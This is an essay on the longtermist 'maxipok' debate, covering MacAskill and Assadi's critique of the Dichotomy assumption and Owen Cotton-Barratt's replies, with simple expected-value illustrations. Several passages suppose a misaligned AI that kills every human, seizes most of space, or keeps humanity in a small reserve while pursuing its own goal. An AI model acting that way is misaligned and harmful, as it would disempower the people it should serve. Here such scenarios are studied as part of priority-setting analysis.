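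The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate in March 2025 on whether to prioritize preventing "our" extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. A note in *Discussion Thread* (2025) defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. An AI takeover that killed every human might therefore not count as our extinction, and preventing it could fall under improving the future. Peter Wildeford, a participant, doubted that the two options were as separate as people think, since much of the risk from global catastrophes doesn't involve literal extinction.

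### Whether good futures converge

Maxipok would be a good guide if futures fell into two clusters, failures of low value and successes of high value, with almost nothing in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it held, nothing we did could put the future outside the two clusters, and changes within a cluster would make little difference. The only way to do much good would be to move the future from the low cluster to the high one.

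Bostrom gave some support to this picture in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which MacAskill and Assadi quote. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would keep getting closer to the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve perhaps 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. They compare this to an object near a planet, which either escapes or gets pulled in.

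Societies may not be strongly drawn toward the best future. An immortal dictator who ruled the world might find out what is good and not care. If knowing what is good would make the dictator want to do it, the dictator could avoid finding out. Such a ruler would also have no competitors to force improvement. Societies without a dictator could also miss the best future through selfishness or mistaken ideals, or because earlier decisions prevented them from reaching it.

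There is a cleverer argument for convergence, based on how people spend money as they get richer. The wish for comfort levels off, while the wish to do good may not, since helping twice as many people seems about twice as good. A person's satisfaction might then be

$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where $x$ is what they spend on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on doing good. The function $f$ levels off, and $g$ keeps rising at a steady rate. Take $f(x) = \ln x$ and $g(y) = y/1000$ as an illustration. An extra dollar spent on oneself adds about $1/x$, which falls to a thousandth once $x$ reaches 1,000. Beyond that point, every further dollar brings more satisfaction if it goes towards doing good. Someone with a billion dollars would keep $1,000 and give away the rest, despite caring only slightly about doing good. Future people may be so rich that even weak moral motives end up directing most of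 their resources.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish desires don't always level off. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who want to do good may also be mistaken about what is good, and might use the universe's resources to build endless temples to their god.

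The formula also describes an AI that gives a little weight to human survival and far more to some other goal. It would keep people in a reserve, which would take few resources, and use almost everything it had for the other goal. Gaining more resources would bring this AI no closer to what humans value.

Even perfect convergence within human society wouldn't increase a fixed share of resources. A free humanity with a tenth of the accessible universe might learn to use it as well as possible, but would still achieve only a tenth of the best future's value. MacAskill and Assadi use this as a general argument against Dichotomy. If groups with different values divide up space, the future's value could fall anywhere from almost nothing to almost the maximum, depending on how much space goes to the groups that use it best.

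A defender could answer that the number of groups matters. If thousands of groups divided up space, their good and bad uses of it might average out to about the same total however the division went, and survival until then would matter most. This might be true of a division among many human societies, but it is much less plausible for a division between humanity and one misaligned AI, because nothing averages out if a single party holds 90% of space.

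MacAskill and Assadi consider another way to defend Dichotomy without convergence, besides a low ceiling on value. The best use of resources may be so much better than the rest that only a future devoted to it is worth much. They call this hypothetical use "valorium". If it creates a thousand times as much value as almost anything else we are likely to do, a universe full of happy human cities would be worth about a thousandth of the best future, and in practice its value would differ little from that of kept humanity.

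The important comparison is between the best use of resources and the uses that people are *likely* to choose, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about it. The best use probably beats nearly all *possible* uses, since most ways of arranging matter create nothing valuable, but people can still choose rare arrangements, as carmakers do when they build working cars. In any case, some groups might produce valorium while others didn't, so the value of the future could still fall anywhere between the extremes.

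Their last general argument is that we should be uncertain. If we give some probability to a world with two sharp clusters and some to a world where futures vary smoothly, our overall expectations include plenty of futures in the middle. Acting as though Dichotomy were true because the stakes would then be higher would commit us to favoring even more extreme theories, such as one on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than the rest. Our decisions would then depend on whichever theory was most extreme.

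Maxipok could also be right if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that persistence scepticism supports the narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. AI systems could carry on such a civilisation after killing every human, so the rule would not support AI alignment, Ord's highest priority.

### Defending maxipok as a rule of thumb

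In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) summarised their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped to develop the expected-value definition, objected in replies that appear in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He begins by saying that a rule of thumb can't be false. Nobody expects it to be right every time, so we should ask how often it is right and whether another rule would do better. One case where maxipok fails, such as Strong World Government, doesn't settle this.

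Cotton-Barratt also thinks that maxipok depends on a much weaker claim than Dichotomy. He is more sympathetic to the idea that *most* possible lock-ins that would move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so a rule against existential catastrophe would cover them. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

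This weaker claim is much easier to believe, since a lasting 5% loss, as in the world-government case, may well be less common than a loss of nearly everything. But the claim fits some AI outcomes better than others. Kept humanity falls below 10% for anyone who cares mostly about the size of the future, and well above it for someone who thinks a billion comfortable people are most of what matters. A free humanity with a fifth of the universe would be above 10% on either view, so it would count as good enough under the rule, despite the loss of the other four fifths.

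Cotton-Barratt also complains that MacAskill and Assadi refute a very strong version of maxipok and then recommend something else without showing that it works better. They suggest, for example, delaying AGI through international agreements, temporarily banning space settlement, putting clauses in major treaties that force later governments to renew them, and preventing any one company or country from dominating AGI. Cotton-Barratt welcomes these suggestions but wants practical guidelines for finding actions that work better than maxipok.

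A guideline for choosing between preventing extinction and improving humanity's share of the future would have to take into account the probability and size of each gain. As a rough comparison, suppose a full future is worth 100 units. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains 1 unit on average if survival would lead to a full future. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity will one day have to divide up space with AI systems, and that careful preparation would increase its share from 10% to 15%. If the AI systems waste their part, the preparation also gains 1 unit on average, since it has a 20% chance of adding 5. If the chance of such a bargain were only 2%, the preparation would gain a tenth as much. Maxipok would give the preparation no credit in either case if both shares counted as existential catastrophes or both counted as OK.
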